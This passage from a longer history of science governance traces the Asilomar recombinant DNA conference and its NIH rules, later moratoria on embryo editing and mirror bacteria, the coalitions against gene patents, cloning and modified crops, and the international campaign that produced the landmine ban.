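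The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg drew up the final guest list. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, had no representative at the meeting. The organisers invited one member, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who could not come, and they turned down the younger researcher he suggested instead. The group sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

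David Baltimore, another of the organisers, reminded everyone at the start that the subject was safety. They would not discuss whether to do the research at all, or how to keep it out of biological weapons. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the campaign site GMWatch quotes, says they also excluded human genetic modification.

The scientists nearly failed to agree even on the narrow question. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions that one working group had proposed, and the biochemist Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. Berg later said the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, also championed breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, the lawyers explained who might have to pay if something escaped,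 and one said the secretary of labor might end up making the rules.

The organisers stayed up most of the night writing a statement. The next morning the participants approved it, with four or five voting against, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks and a shower on the way out. The scientists kept a few experiments on hold, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

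An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day. Permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. The committee's first full draft was looser than the statement, and 48 biologists signed a protest. Berg objected too, and the committee tightened the text that December. The final version, issued on 23 June 1976, required some experiments to use strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

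The NIH could not legally regulate anyone, but it could refuse to fund people who broke the rules. That covered most universities but no private companies. Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a University of California laboratory trying to copy the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the material.

### When other people joined in

Fredrickson recalls respectful press coverage of Asilomar, but Time's *Doomsday* describes scare headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after Asilomar and complained that the scientists had been making public policy "in private".

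The biggest local fight was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard and talked about Frankenstein. At the first city council hearing, on the day the NIH guidelines came out, he objected to the scientists' abbreviations and told them to "refrain from using the alphabet" (the recording is in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments in the two highest containment classes. The council also voted for a citizens' review board.

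According to a City of Cambridge letter (1976), the city manager chose local residents for the board, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, rather than supporters and opponents of the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed. The council then made nearly all the board's recommendations law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted for them.

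Several other towns passed ordinances, as did the states of Maryland and New York. New York's governor had vetoed an earlier bill in 1977 after "furious lobbying" by biologists (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015).

Many researchers now wanted a federal law, because one national standard seemed better than a different rule in every town, but they opposed the one Kennedy proposed. His bill would have created an eleven-member commission, with a majority of non-biologists, to license laboratories and set safety standards. In August 1977 the microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson described "an amazing coalition" of scientific societies against it (Fields, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*). The societies wanted to leave authority with the NIH's parent department and much of the supervision with committees at each institution, on which researchers would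 have many seats.

A House bill came closer to this. It would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private laboratories for two years (Zimmerman, *The Recombinant DNA Act*). Harvard lobbied for the federal law to override state and local ones, and withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that provision (The Harvard Crimson, *Red Tape and DNA*). Congress passed no bill. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) count 14 bills between the NIH guidelines and the end of 1978 in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, while Distillations puts the total at 16.

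The scientists' lobbying was probably the largest single reason the legislation failed. Kennedy put off action on the bill in September 1977 and later dropped it in the face of their opposition. The societies had the advantage that stopping a bill is easier than passing one. According to Xconomy, mutual dislike between two House chairmen also helped to defeat the legislation. Experts who met in 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and by early 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm.

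### Restraint or self-protection?

Admirers of Asilomar say the scientists held up their own careers to protect other people, while critics say they kept regulation in their own hands. *spineless again*, by the advocacy group Biosafety Now, reproduces an email in which the historian Susan Wright argues that the conference was meant to support an existing decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls. On this view, the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses because those would have raised questions that biologists could not claim to settle alone.

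The timeline supports the admirers' view of the letter and the critics' view of much of what came afterwards. The two views are compatible, since people can sincerely want safe laboratories and also want to decide what counts as safe. Berg postponed the SV40 experiment in 1971, and Baltimore set aside work on polio to observe the halt. It's hard to explain these decisions as a manoeuvre against regulations, because nobody had yet proposed any. By February 1975 the threat of regulation was clear. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' talks made the participants determined to "close ranks" and show that scientists could finish what they had started. By 1977 Berg was travelling the country to argue against new restrictions, and he told one Californian legislator that a state bill was naive and insulting.

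The outcome in Cambridge complicates both sides' arguments. The citizens' board ended up close to the NIH's position, so the scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought. This agreement also suggests that the rules were reasonable, whoever wrote them. But the board could start from guidelines that experts had already debated for more than a year, while the participants at Asilomar had no comparable guidelines.

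Leaving out the larger questions made agreement possible. Many of the organisers met again in 2000 and concluded that the conference had succeeded only because they had limited it to safety, according to one of the non-scientists who attended in 1975 (*The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, Genetic Literacy Project, 2015).

The Berg letter got attention, changed conduct and led to a rule, the NIH guidelines, though these were a condition of funding and not a law. Whether the change lasted depends on what one expected of it. The NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Fredrickson, writing a decade later, still describes them as governing public and private use. The precautions in the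 Asilomar statement were always meant to be relaxed if the dangers turned out to be small, so the loosening was hardly a defeat for the scientists who proposed them. People who wanted a public debate about altering living things got very little that lasted.

### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing, one of the subjects left out in 1975, came up again forty years later. It means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that any resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made it practical. In March 2015, Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists in urging colleagues not to try it in patients. The next month, a Chinese team published the first editing experiments on human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies.

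In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. They didn't say who would decide whether that consensus existed and, unlike the 1974 signers, they set no date for a review.

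Fifteen days after the summit closed, President Obama signed a budget with a rider, a short clause attached to a spending bill, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A clinical trial in the United States needs the agency's permission, so no such trial can lawfully begin. Spivak and colleagues complain that Congress cut short the national conversation the summit was meant to open. They add that the rider also blocks treatments to prevent inherited disease using a donor's mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA.

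The summit cannot have caused the rider, because a House committee had already written it into a draft bill that June. Scientists' alarm that spring may have contributed to it. Congress has to renew the rider with each budget and has kept doing so. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The rider has lasted more than a decade, although the scientists at the summit had not asked for it.

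In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. He had needed only a fertility clinic, willing couples and tools that any well-equipped laboratory could buy, and there was no equivalent of the NIH to stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a criminal offence.

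In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing. They wanted governments to pledge to allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave notice and consulted widely. The director of the NIH supported them. The call got attention, but governments did not take up the proposal, and no international agreement followed. Many European countries had banned the practice long before. China did tighten its rules, but its health ministry had published draft regulations the month before the article appeared. The scandal over He Jiankui's gene-edited babies therefore explains that change better than the article does.

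In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and the industry's trade alliance asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat patients by making edits that cannot be inherited, and had good reason to worry that another scandal would damage their field. The group was broader than the one in 1974 because it included companies. By the end of the year its call had drawn attention but had little other effect, and several American start-ups were openly working on embryo editing. The appropriations rider keeps them from running trials in the United States, but they can still look for a country that would allow the trials.

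### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, an organism built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA from "right-handed" sugars; a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but the scientists thought that building a whole bacterium was at least a decade away.

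Several of the signers had something to lose from a halt. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks, before the article appeared. The analysis therefore changed her mind, and the declaration publicized it. The signers asked funders not to support the creation of mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They did not seek to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because some could make useful drugs.

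In some ways the situation resembles 1974. The field is small and expensive, a handful of public agencies and foundations could cut off its funding, and nobody is selling anything yet. The main difference is that this halt has no planned end. Scientists give up little by observing it while mirror bacteria remain out of reach, but they will give up more as chemists get closer, which chemists can do by making mirror molecules that the halt's proponents want to permit. Researchers have already begun to argue about which steps toward mirror bacteria should be off limits.

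The first responses to the warning came mostly from scientists and advisers. Researchers held further meetings in 2025, including one in Paris and one in Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. At the end of that year, no country had a law specifically against them. A few researchers have changed their plans. Most of the field had no such work to stop, so it's too early to say whether anyone would hold back once making a mirror bacterium became feasible.

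## Mixed coalitions against gene patents, cloning and modified crops, 1983–2005

Biologists kept the early debate over genetics largely to themselves. From 1983, much broader alliances tried to restrict changes to human heredity, gene patents and the cloning of human embryos. Their members included television evangelists, rabbis, feminists and environmentalists. These alliances won very little legislation. A looser set of European groups campaigned against genetically modified crops and won a halt to new approvals, then rules that still apply.

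### Two religious declarations

In June 1983 Jeremy Rifkin, an author who ran a small Washington group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, released a resolution against engineering the human germline (the eggs, sperm and early embryos whose genes pass to later generations). The signers, who wanted Congress to prohibit it, ranged from Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Christian group Sojourners. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) describes them as the most diverse group of the century to unite behind a specific piece of social legislation. The magazine counted about 60 signers, while *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) counts 51 religious leaders and theologians, five natural scientists and a social scientist.

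Some of the resolution's signers seem to have understood it differently. Hilts (1983) collected their comments in a Washington Post article, *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*. James Draper, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, said of gene engineering that "we just shouldn't do it". John Allin, the presiding Episcopal bishop, called the resolution a way of encouraging discussion, so he and Draper can hardly have been asking Congress for the same law. The Moral Majority's spokesman had no objection to using gene engineering to eliminate Tay-Sachs disease. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman would have allowed work that directly helped a living person, which is at least compatible with a germline ban, since treating a patient need not affect eggs or sperm.

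Alexander Capron, who had directed a presidential commission on bioethics, called the statement "misguided and irresponsible" because it lumped important treatments that were close with others that were far off. The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, accused the signers of condemning future children to suffering. He also said he generally agreed with them "on technical grounds" and wanted a commission to monitor the science. The Moral Majority's spokesman wanted a federal commission too, so he was closer to Baltimore than to Draper.

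American policy ended up near what the signers had asked for, though probably not because of them. In June 1980 three senior clergy, one Protestant, one Jewish and one Catholic, wrote to President Carter asking for a review of genetic experiments on humans. Their letter gave Capron's commission the subject. *Crossing the Germline Barrier* (Krimsky, 2015) credits the letter with creating the commission, but Congress had already authorised it in 1978. In November 1982, seven months before Rifkin's resolution, the commission distinguished changes to a patient's ordinary body cells from changes that children would inherit, and recommended "especially close scrutiny" of the inheritable ones.

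The NIH then turned this distinction into a rule. Over lunch on 1 April 1985, three members of a working group, including Capron, drafted a statement that the NIH's review committee would not "at present" consider proposals for germline changes. The statement stayed in the NIH's guidance until 2019.

Walters and colleagues write that the working group, on which Walters sat, wanted a safe haven for research on body cells. Rifkin's campaign may well have made that goal more urgent, but it cannot have been the source of the distinction. The rule was also much weaker than a prohibition, because it did not bind privately funded researchers and the NIH could drop it at any time. By offering to review the experiments itself, the NIH also forestalled a new regulatory agency that several congressional leaders wanted. Nobody gave up much, because techniques for correcting human genes were still years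 or decades away.

Patents, by contrast, were already making money when Rifkin turned to them. On 18 May 1995 he and allies from the United Methodist Church presented the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting. About 185 Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders had signed it, but 91 of them were Catholic bishops, according to William Friend, a Catholic bishop who signed it himself (Friend, in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*).

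The signers asked the Patent Office to stop granting gene patents until Congress could ban them, according to the Roanoke Times' *Religious Leaders Speak Against Patenting Genes* (1995). Robinson, a trade reporter, wrote that Rifkin wanted a voluntary moratorium until Congress had examined the question, a much smaller request. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) suggests that the organisers recruited so many people partly because some of their statements were ambiguous. Richard Land of the Southern Baptists regarded altering life forms as a revolt against God. Rabbi David Saperstein thought people had a duty to reduce suffering in God's creation, which sounds more like an argument for genetic medicine. Friend thought Catholics should treat patents on human genes and patents on animal genes as separate issues.

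The theologian Ted Peters, who reports Saperstein's view in First Things' *Patenting Life*, thought the appeal's theology was poor and its legal argument worse, because the Patent Office does not grant patents on things that exist in nature. But the signers had more of a point than Peters allowed, because the office was granting patents on human genes that scientists had merely isolated from the body. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that isolating a gene does not make it an invention. The plaintiffs, mainly scientists, doctors and patients, had gone to court instead of to Congress.

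In 1995, Carl Feldbaum, who led the Biotechnology Industry Organization, replied that without patents, companies could not have paid for the research behind 29 drugs then on sale. A Parkinson's disease group warned of a "scare campaign". Paul Berg, whose 1974 letter had halted recombinant DNA experiments, called the issue "moot" because almost any laboratory could now synthesise a stretch of DNA.

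The appeal made front pages, but nobody had introduced a bill for the signers to support. The Southern Baptist Convention called for its own moratorium that summer and talked of pressuring prominent Southern Baptist politicians. BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995) found little sign that politicians had noticed and reported that the industry had decided to avoid escalating the dispute. A year later, the promised legislation had not appeared and there was little activity in the churches (BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996)).

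### Two kinds of cloning

The campaign against human cloning went further because its members lobbied as well as signing statements. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from an adult. If the egg develops, the embryo has almost exactly the same genes as the adult. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep this way. The sheep, Dolly, was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

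In reproductive cloning, a doctor would put a cloned embryo into a womb to develop into a baby. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists would grow the embryo in a dish for about a week and then remove its stem cells, which would destroy it. They hoped to turn the cells into tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject. Because both procedures start by making a cloned embryo, a law can stop both by banning that step, or it can ban only the transfer to a womb and leave the research legal.

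Abortion opponents wanted the wider ban because they thought an embryo deserved the same protection as any other person. Some feminists wanted it because they feared that a trade in cloned embryos would turn women's eggs and wombs into commodities (Center for Genetics and Society, *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate*). Others on the left expected companies to use cloning to sell genetically designed children to the rich. Andrew Kimbrell, who ran a left-leaning technology group, insisted that the ban was "not about abortion rights" (Washington Examiner, *Knock Off the Cloning*). Friends of the Earth joined them in early 2002, while women's health groups split over the ban (The Washington Post, 2002).

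National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) describes three camps that coordinated through e-mail and small meetings. One consisted of anti-abortion organisations, another was led by William Kristol, editor of the conservative Weekly Standard, and the third consisted of groups that supported abortion rights. An affiliate of Kristol's group spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements. The anti-abortion groups played down their own part so that their new allies could approach liberal senators. A lobbyist for the Catholic bishops said the left brought "a whole different mode of argument" that did not depend on the pro-life one.

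This was an incompletely theorised agreement. The members' different motives did little harm in themselves, but their disagreement about what to do caused trouble. Most of the left-leaning groups wanted a moratorium on research cloning, not a permanent ban. Rifkin, however, appeared beside the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, to support the permanent ban (Sen. Sam Brownback's *Broad Coalition Supports Brownback-Landrieu Cloning Ban* (2002)). Some liberal signers of the anti-cloning petitions withdrew. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* criticises the moratorium petition for giving no end date and no reason for one, which made the moratorium hard to tell from a ban.

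### Deadlock in Congress

On 31 July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to make any human cloning a crime. A substitute from Representative James Greenwood, which would have banned cloning to produce babies but allowed it for research, had lost by 178 to 249 (Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300*). The full ban had the votes of 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents, according to the anti-abortion group Human Life Action. One of the independents was Bernie Sanders, who later took the same side as the conservative strategist Steve Bannon over AI.

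The left wing of the alliance made less difference to this vote than the publicity suggests. National Journal credits its lobbyists with winning almost 20 House Democrats who favoured abortion rights, but the bill would still have passed by 245 to 182 if 20 members had switched sides. The alliance needed its liberal members to win votes in the Senate, where a handful could decide the outcome.

The anti-cloning coalition could not get the full ban passed, partly because its opponents had a mixed coalition too. About 70 patients' associations, companies and universities had formed the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research. Forty Nobel laureates opposed the full ban, as did former president Gerald Ford, who pointed out that safety rules had been enough to settle the dispute over recombinant DNA. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, supported research cloning. Senator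 Orrin Hatch, an abortion opponent, sponsored a bill to allow it, and Connie Mack, a former Republican senator with an anti-abortion record, lobbied for it. Sick people were the research camp's most persuasive advocates, while the anti-cloning side could describe a future market in designer babies but had no existing victims who could testify at a hearing.

In practice, either bill needed the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. In June 2002 about 20 had not said how they would vote, according to BioWorld, and an industry lobbyist doubted that even the narrower bill had reached 60. Senator Sam Brownback, the full ban's sponsor, rejected the Democrats' terms for a debate. He tried to attach a ban on cloning patents to a terrorism bill and lost by 65 to 31. He also suggested a two-year moratorium, which was closer to what his left-wing allies had wanted from the start. A federation of biological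 societies told senators to reject it, arguing that no scientific question needed to be settled first. Berg's 1974 moratorium, by contrast, had led up to a meeting about safety.

The House passed the full ban again on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155, after rejecting the narrower version by 174 to 231. *Human Cloning* (Johnson 2003), a report for Congress, describes the two rival bills then before the Senate, neither of which became law. Any American restrictions specifically on cloning came from the states.

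Hardly anyone in this dispute favoured cloning babies. The biotechnology industry accepted a ban on it, and the president's bioethics council voted for one unanimously in 2002. The council also voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning, but that margin overstates the opposition. Nine members had first voted to let the research proceed under regulation, and two of them then changed their votes to allow more time for discussion, although neither had any ethical objection to the research. Leon Kass, the council's chairman, wrote in *How One Clone Leads to Another* (The New York Times, 2003) that opposition to cloning children was "practically unanimous" and that Congress had still failed to act.

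Supporters of the full ban refused a narrower bill that nearly everyone else would have accepted, because they considered it worse than no law. It would have made it legal to create cloned embryos but a crime to let them develop into babies, so in their view it effectively required scientists to destroy them. They also argued that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, nobody could stop a doctor from transferring one to a woman's uterus.

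The other side could also accept having no law. The Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to stop anyone from cloning a baby, though some lawyers doubted it had that power. Industry preferred regulation by the agency to a new statute. Abortion opponents had a budget rider that, since 1996, had barred federal health money from research that destroyed embryos. Both camps preferred the existing situation to losing on research, so their shared opposition to cloning babies never produced a law.

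### The same split at the United Nations

The United Nations General Assembly began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning in December 2001. By 2003 it had two rival drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and more than 40 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about cloning for research.

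On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The voting record in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* shows that all 14 sponsors of the narrower treaty voted for the delay. They preferred no treaty to the risk of a broader one.

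The next year, the delegates gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration. It asks governments to ban all human cloning, but only "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life (UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*). A government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can read this as permitting it. Even so, on 8 March 2005 only 84 countries, fewer than half of the members, voted for the declaration, while 34 voted against and 37 abstained.

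Britain had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, but it voted against the declaration because the text also covered cloning for research (Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*). China, France, Japan and South Korea also voted no. Spain had co-sponsored the full ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration in 2005, after a change of government. Countries with active research programmes were therefore prominent among those that rejected even a non-binding request. It is hard to find any laboratory that changed its plans because of the declaration.

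The cloning campaigns show a weakness of mixed coalitions that counting their members does not reveal. Changing the scope of a demand can win new allies but lose a larger group. A ban on only cloned babies would have had far more support in principle, but it would have driven away the abortion opponents who did most of the campaign's work. Banning the research as well kept their support but turned patients, universities and much of the Republican establishment into opponents. A better-worded declaration would not have solved this, because the two sides already understood each other.

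### Modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe also wanted different things. Some environmental groups, such as Greenpeace, wanted the crops banned. Many consumer associations would have accepted labels. Small farmers, such as those in the French union Confédération paysanne, disliked depending on seed companies. These groups never had to agree on a single bill, and they achieved more than any of the American alliances.

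Two events in 1996 made the issue urgent. In March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of modified soybeans arrived, mixed in with ordinary ones. Soy goes into a large share of processed food, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified kind. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a modified maize over the objections of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it.

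Supermarkets acted next. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its large competitors and several big food manufacturers did the same during 1999. The companies could do this without a vote in parliament, and they gave up little, because the first modified crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers almost nothing. A chain that kept modified soy risked losing customers to one that had dropped it.

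In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to deny an approval the majority it needed. The Commission could legally have approved crops anyway, as it had with the maize, but after that experience it did not try. The EU approved no new modified crops until May 2004.

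The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt on approvals. The WTO's panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that several countries' own bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified food was safe. By then the EU had resumed approvals, under rules that required a label on any food in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient came from modified crops. Most large food companies chose to avoid the ingredients rather than print the label. Since 2015 EU countries have also been able to forbid cultivation on their own territory without proving that a crop is dangerous, and more than half of them soon did so. However, the rules may not cover the next generation of plants, because EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to exempt many gene-edited ones.

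BSE cannot fully explain Europe's reaction, though it is the usual explanation and surely hurt trust in officials who called a food safe. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes in February 1996, and sales stayed strong after the BSE announcement. Austria had found no BSE in its own cattle when more than 1.2 million people, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997. Austria's government had banned the maize two months earlier, so the petition cannot have caused the ban, although it would have made the ban harder to lift.

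The approval system probably mattered more than the food scare to how long the halt lasted. A modified crop could not go on sale in the EU until the authorities approved it, so opponents won whenever the authorities failed to agree. A government that wanted labels and a campaigner who wanted a permanent ban could both support a delay. In the United States, the Patent Office went on issuing gene patents and laboratories could go on cloning embryos unless Congress acted, so disagreement among the campaigners, or between them and everyone else, helped the supporters of patents and cloning.

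## The landmine ban and the campaigns that copied it, 1991–2026

Deadlock, which had helped the opponents of modified crops, hurt the campaigners against landmines. The United Nations talks on mines worked by consensus, so any one government could block a ban. In 1996 a group of governments that supported a ban started separate talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans anti-personnel mines completely. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

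Campaigns against cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons have since used the same method, each with less success than the last. The landmine treaty is also in trouble, because five of Russia's neighbours have left it since December 2025.

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when anyone, whether a soldier or a child collecting firewood, steps on it or touches a wire. It costs a few dollars and works for decades after a war ends. The treaty does not cover mines that only a vehicle can set off.

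### How six organisations became a thousand

In late 1991 Bobby Muller, a paralysed former marine who ran the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, hired an aid worker named Jody Williams to find out whether charities could campaign together against landmines. The foundation and five partners launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. The partners were Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights in the United States, Medico International in Germany, Handicap International in France, and the Mines Advisory Group in Britain. Williams and the campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, counted more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

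The campaign had no central office. Members met regularly to agree on strategy and next steps, and then each national group did whatever suited its own country. Williams thinks the groups did the work themselves because they had no headquarters to leave it to. Asking for only one thing also helped. A retired soldier who accepted war and a monk who rejected it could both support a ban on one weapon without having to discuss anything else.

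Different members were useful for different reasons. Veterans were hard to dismiss as ignorant of war, and Muller's foundation had money and contacts in Congress. Doctors could describe the injuries and count them. Rutherford (1999), in *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, repeats a Red Cross estimate that one in 236 Cambodians was an amputee, compared with one in 22,000 Americans. Deminers such as MAG's founder Rae McGrath, a former British army engineer, knew how often soldiers laid mines without marking or mapping them. Churches and religious orders already had people in the villages. In Cambodia, the Jesuit Refugee Service worked with disabled former soldiers who became some of the campaign's best-known speakers, and monks marched through Phnom Penh in April 1996.

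Williams says the landmine campaign relied on telephones, faxes and personal visits until well into 1996, and hardly ever used e-mail to lobby governments. A popular story in the 1990s had given e-mail much of the credit for the campaign's success. Muller criticized that story more harshly than Williams did, and credited money and political strength instead.

### Putting the generals on the defensive

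As late as 1994, every government accepted that landmines were legal. In March 1995, Belgium became the first country to ban them domestically. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) argues that private organisations first made the public concerned about mines by showing victims and quoting alarming totals. In its account, they then persuaded governments to judge mines by what they did to civilians, which made the military arguments for them look weaker by comparison.

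The political scientist Richard Price explained this second step in a 1998 study, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. Normally, people who want to outlaw a weapon have to prove that it breaks the laws of war. The campaigners instead pointed to the injuries and asked armies to prove that they could not manage without mines. They also compared mines with weapons that were already widely condemned, such as poison gas. Price called this "grafting", or attaching a new rule to one that people already accept. The aim was stigmatisation, making a weapon so disreputable that even countries outside a ban suffer consequences for using it.

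The campaign's members had good records from clinics and minefields, but the global totals were guesses. The US State Department estimated that there were 80 to 110 million mines in the ground in 1994 and 59 to 69 million in 1998, and clearance accounted for very little of the difference.

The campaign also had good timing. Williams credits the end of the Cold War, which left smaller countries freer to act without the superpowers. A Canadian official who worked on the treaty said that little else was on the arms control agenda, so negotiators had few distractions. Campaigners with the same evidence and members would probably have made no progress in 1983.

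### Canada's challenge

At France's request, governments reopened the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with weak rules on mines. They met three times between September 1995 and May 1996 and worked by consensus, so they agreed only on what the least willing government would accept. The new rules required armies to use detectable mines, and either to fence and mark them or to fit them with a self-destruct device. Governments could take up to nine years to comply with some of these rules.

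While those talks were failing, the campaign asked governments that supported a ban to identify themselves and began meeting them in Geneva. Some campaigners worried that the governments would take over the process and weaken the ban. On the last day of the official talks, Canada offered to host the pro-ban governments in October.

About fifty governments met in Ottawa and signed a declaration promising to work for a legally binding ban at the earliest possible date. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then closed the meeting by inviting them back to sign a finished treaty by the end of 1997. According to Williams, even the governments most in favour were "horrified". But they had just endorsed the goal and could not easily explain why they needed longer. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block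 it. Williams believes the final treaty was stronger than the draft.

The Ottawa declaration is probably the clearest case of a signature that later limited what its signers could do, although the United States signed it and never joined the treaty. Axworthy's challenge worked on governments that wanted a ban but expected to spend ten years discussing it, and it took away their excuse for waiting.

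Other events also helped. Britain's Labour Party won the May 1997 election and announced within weeks that the country would give up anti-personnel mines. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 and died the day before the Oslo talks opened, which brought them enormous coverage. Ninety-seven governments had already committed themselves to a treaty in Brussels that June, so her death cannot explain why the treaty exists, but it may have made asking for exceptions more awkward.

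The treaty bans making, using, storing and transferring the mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can extend the second deadline. An inspector could easily tell which members had broken the treaty, but it does not provide for any permanent inspectors. The campaign took on much of the monitoring through a yearly report called Landmine Monitor.

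### Did armies simply not need the weapon?

Sceptics reply that governments gave up something they hardly needed. Most of the early members had no hostile neighbour and no plans to fight a land war at home. Countries with a dangerous border, including India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, mostly stayed out. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, joined only in 2012. A 1996 study of conflicts since 1940, written for the Red Cross, found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had been decisive in any of them.

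Rutherford concedes part of this, since he expects private organisations to succeed mainly against weapons of "dubious military utility". He also argues that strategic interest can explain which governments signed but not why they were discussing a ban. That seems right, because mines were no more useful in 1985 than in 1995, yet almost nobody in 1985 was proposing to abolish them. The campaign is therefore the better explanation for the timing, though military value better explains who joined.

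Williams and Rutherford both took part in these events, so they are unlikely to underrate what campaigners did. Williams coordinated the campaign, and Rutherford, who lost both legs to a mine in Somalia, helped to found a survivors' group.

The campaigners also helped shape the judgement that mines were of little use. Armies seldom reviewed their minefields until someone asked them to. But this made part of the case for the ban depend on military evidence, which could change.

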